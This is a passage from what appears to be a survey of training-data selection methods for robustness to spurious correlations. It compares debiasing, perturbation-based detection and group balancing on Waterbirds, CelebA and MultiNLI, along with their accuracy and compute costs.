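$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c.$$

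With 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the real one. With 60%, it would have to be five times as strong. With 50%, the condition can't hold, which is another reason why balancing works.

Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two models. After each pass, the first gives more weight to the examples that are easiest for it, so it mainly learns the spurious feature. The second trains with the first model's log probabilities added to its own outputs. If the first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 before the second has learnt anything. If it gives the correct class of a counterexample a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and the second model has to learn the real feature to reduce it.

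Each example then has two difficulty scores, and the selection draws on examples with and without the spurious correlation. A 10% subset of Waterbirds raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 11.33%. D3M reported a larger gain, but with a much larger subset.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a simpler signal. A fully trained network has a low loss on nearly everything, but it has memorised the counterexamples one by one. Changing the inputs slightly therefore flips its predictions on counterexamples far more often than on other examples. The test takes two passes through the network per training example. Rebalancing with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. True group labels gave 85.8%, so the signal provided over four fifths of the gain from labels. This is promising for a test that needs so little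 compute, but Waterbirds has an unusually strong spurious correlation.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, criticise earlier work for relying on cases where the spurious feature is easy to detect, for example because 97% of a class has it. Their pruning method is for settings where the feature is harder to detect, but they report that it also matches or beats the best previous results in the easier settings.

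### Counting the costs separately

The amount of data removed for robustness varies across methods and datasets. Balancing Waterbirds leaves 4.7% of the data, while D3M leaves about 80% of the CelebA age dataset. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that the size at which subsets of difficult examples start to help also varies between datasets.

The loss in average accuracy depends on how the average weights each group. When Chaudhuri and colleagues balanced Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 89% to 93%, probably because rare combinations of bird and background are much more common in the test set than in the training set. On MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues weighted every group equally in the average, and balancing still lowered it from 80.9% to 73.6% while raising worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the class quotas of Vysogorets and colleagues gave an average accuracy 1.1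 points lower than a random half of the data did. In DRCS, a stronger penalty $\lambda$ widens the range of shifts that the guarantee covers but can lower ordinary accuracy.

Selecting the subset also takes computation. To estimate the effects for D3M, Jain and colleagues used 100 models, each trained on half the data. If each model made the usual number of passes over its half, this took as much computation as 50 full training runs. Removing a fifth of the data saves a fifth of each later run, so it would take 250 runs to recover that computation. Balancing groups takes almost no computation but requires a group label for every training example.

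Finally, worst-case selection can guard against a worse shift than the one that occurs in deployment. In the illustrative model without shared learning, suppose the minority's share will be between 5% and 20%. The worst-case split for that range keeps 351 majority and 249 minority examples. The table shows how the error rates of three 600-example subsets change with the minority's share.

| Minority share in deployment | Best average | Hedge up to 20% | Hedge up to 100% |
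|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

If no shift occurs, the limited hedge lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and the full hedge lowers it by 2.2. The full hedge beats the split with the best average accuracy only when the minority's share exceeds 24.5%, so it still does worse than no hedge if that share rises from 5% to 20%.

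A similar calculation is possible with real accuracies, using the CelebA results from Chaudhuri and colleagues. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. If they are the least accurate group both with and without balancing, and the other groups keep their relative proportions, the balanced model is more accurate overall than the unbalanced one once blond men exceed about 9% of the deployment images, roughly ten times their share in training.
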